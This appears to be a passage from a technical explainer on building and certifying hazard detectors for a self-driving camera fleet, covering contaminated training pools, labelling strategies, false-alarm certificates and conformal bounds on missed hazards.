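If the engineer instead labels the 100 frames with the highest scores, nearly all of them will show ladders or mattresses. This proves that the pool is contaminated and takes a thirtieth of the labelling effort of the random audit. The engineer can then delete the hazards, as Label-Trim does.

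Labelling all 1,000 frames above the threshold also shows how far off the threshold is. Labellers would find 406 normal frames among them, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.041% instead of the intended 0.1%.

The 1,000 highest-scoring frames will probably not include the tarpaulins. If the 200 tarpaulin frames were the pool's only hazards, there would be about an 82% chance that those 1,000 frames were all normal, and the engineer might then conclude that the pool was clean.

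Engineers could also look for these hazards using evidence that doesn't depend on the camera's scores, such as clips in which the driver braked hard or swerved, or in which lidar measured an object where the camera showed an empty road. This can turn up hazards that the detector scores as normal. But a driver may run over a flat tarpaulin without reacting, and lidar may not distinguish it from the road surface. Reported incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, so their number doesn't give an estimate of ε.

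Bai, Zhang and Nowak (*AHA*, 2024) studied which images people should label to retrain the detector. Their method uses a binary search that allows for noisy answers to look for the score at which hazards and other images are equally common. People then label equal numbers of images on either side of that score, where the detector is least certain.

In one test, the unlabelled images were 30% ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 40% blurred or otherwise altered ones, and 30% textures, which served as the hazards. For each strategy, the table shows what turned up among the 500 labelled images and the FPR95 after retraining.

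| Images labelled | Ordinary | Altered | Hazards | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 87 | 413 | 8.47% |
| Nearest to the usual 95% threshold | 67 | 263 | 170 | 9.50% |
| AHA | 17 | 219 | 264 | 4.69% |

Labelling the highest-scoring pictures found the most hazards, but labelling the pictures AHA selected produced the better detector. Many of the top-scoring hazards were presumably so obvious that the detector learned little from their labels, while from AHA's labels it also learned which altered pictures were normal. A fleet's detector similarly needs to distinguish fog from obstacles.

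In the camera pool, ladders and mattresses become as common as normal frames at a score of about 3.8, near the 550th-highest frame. The search would have to find that point in a pool where almost every randomly labelled frame is normal, which is much harder than in a pool with 30% hazards. AHA would also pass over the tarpaulins, because normal frames far outnumber them at every score.

### Certifying the false-alarm rate

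After cleaning the pool and resetting the threshold, the engineer needs to check the result on independent data. Wang provides two kinds of certificate for this, both of which limit false alarms but not misses.

The simpler certificate uses clean, labelled inputs that played no part in building the detector. An exact binomial calculation converts the number of these that raise an alarm into an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. The limit is valid however the engineer trained the detector, cleaned the data or chose the threshold.

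Measuring a camera detector's false-alarm rate may take fewer labels than it seems. Suppose the original detector, with its threshold set on the contaminated pool, runs on 100,000 random frames from new drives and flags about 100. People label only the flagged frames and find that 41 are normal, and therefore false alarms. Since hazards are so rare, nearly all of the 100,000 frames are normal, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.053% with 95% confidence.

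The certificate confirms that the detector meets its target of 0.1%, but a rate so far below the target suggests that the threshold is too high. Drift that makes normal frames look more ordinary would also lower the rate, so the audit can't identify the cause. The audit can also miss serious damage. In the earlier example where contaminated training had lowered the hazard scores, the false-alarm rate looked acceptable at 0.85% against a target of 1%, but the detector missed 92% of hazards.

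Wang's other certificate bounds the false-alarm rate without directly testing the finished detector. It combines separately justified limits on the contamination rate, the shares of normal items and hazards that survive trimming, and the distortion that trimming causes. The resulting bound can be very loose. In a simulation with 320 reference items, the true false-alarm rate was 10.5%, but the bound was about 27%. In another with 10,000 items, the true rate was 11.1% and the bound was 15.4%.

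### Putting a limit on misses

Only labelled hazards can show how many hazards a detector misses. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent hazards is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate still consistent with a perfect result:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that catches all 60 hazards in a test has a miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. If it misses three of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 12%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 hazards without a miss.

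Here $n$ counts separate events, not frames. A detector that catches all ten ladders in the fleet's clips could still miss up to 26% of new ones. Treating their 500 frames as independent would give a limit of 0.6%, which is far too low. The engineer also has to decide what counts as catching a ladder. One alarm in 50 frames may be enough if it comes early, but not if the car has already reached the ladder.

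This test covers the whole system at its deployed threshold, so the result includes any damage from a contaminated reference set, contaminated training or drift. It doesn't show which of them is responsible, and it applies only to hazards like those tested, so a test with sixty ladders doesn't measure how well the system detects tarpaulins.

### Setting the threshold on hazards

An engineer who has more labelled hazards than the test needs can use the extra ones to set the threshold. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ranked each new situation against known dangerous ones, instead of against normal ones as the usual conformal method does. This limits misses rather than false alarms.

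An engineer with 30 labelled hazards, for example, can set the threshold at the lowest hazard score. A new hazard of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 31 ranks, so it has a 1/31 (3.2%) chance of scoring lowest, in which case the detector misses it.

In general, if the rule aims for a miss rate of β and has $n$ labelled hazards, Luo and colleagues prove that the actual rate is at most

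$$\beta + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A guaranteed 5% limit on misses therefore takes at least 20 labelled hazards, and the paper finds that about 30 work well. With fewer than 20, the rule flags every input. The paper also proves that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do much better. With ten hazards and the same 5% limit, any such rule must flag at least 45% of safe inputs.

The conformal limit of 5% is an average over possible sets of labelled hazards, so the true miss rate for a particular set can be higher. For a particular set of 30, the chance that it exceeds 5% is $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the threshold on a particular car needs at least 59 labelled hazards without a miss, as the binomial calculation requires.

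Luo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of real driving data, using a system that warned a driver when another car was about to come too close. Misses stayed below the theoretical limit, and false alarms were below 1% in many set-ups. Labelling took little work because the recordings showed whether the cars later came too close, whereas a recording would not automatically show that a grey patch on the road was a tarpaulin.

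Hazards in an unlabelled reference set cannot affect this threshold, because the method doesn't use that set. Contaminated training can still damage the scores, but the damage then causes false alarms. In the camera example, the lowest of 30 ladder scores is typically about 2, and a threshold there flags about 2.5% of normal frames, or 900 an hour. If training on ladders had lowered their average score from 4 to 3, the threshold would fall to about 1 and the detector would flag about 17% of normal frames. Operators would probably notice that many false alarms, but they can overlook extra misses for years.

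*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a similar idea to states that a person has marked as errors. The robot warns when it comes close enough to one of these states. The limit on misses also applies to complete runs, where the chance that a run becomes unsafe without a warning is at most the miss rate multiplied by the share of runs that become unsafe. If the same reasoning held for the fleet, where one clip in a hundred shows a hazard, a 5% limit on misses would mean at most one unwarned hazard in 2,000 clips.

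For a fleet, however, an average can hide misses that occur together. Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee covers each dangerous situation separately and may reassure a single driver more than a company with many cars. They found little correlation between misses in their driving data, but those data contained only one kind of danger. In the invented fleet, four of the 20 hazards are tarpaulins. If the engineer calibrated the detector on ladders alone, the detector could stay within its 5% limit for ladders and still miss all four tarpaulins.
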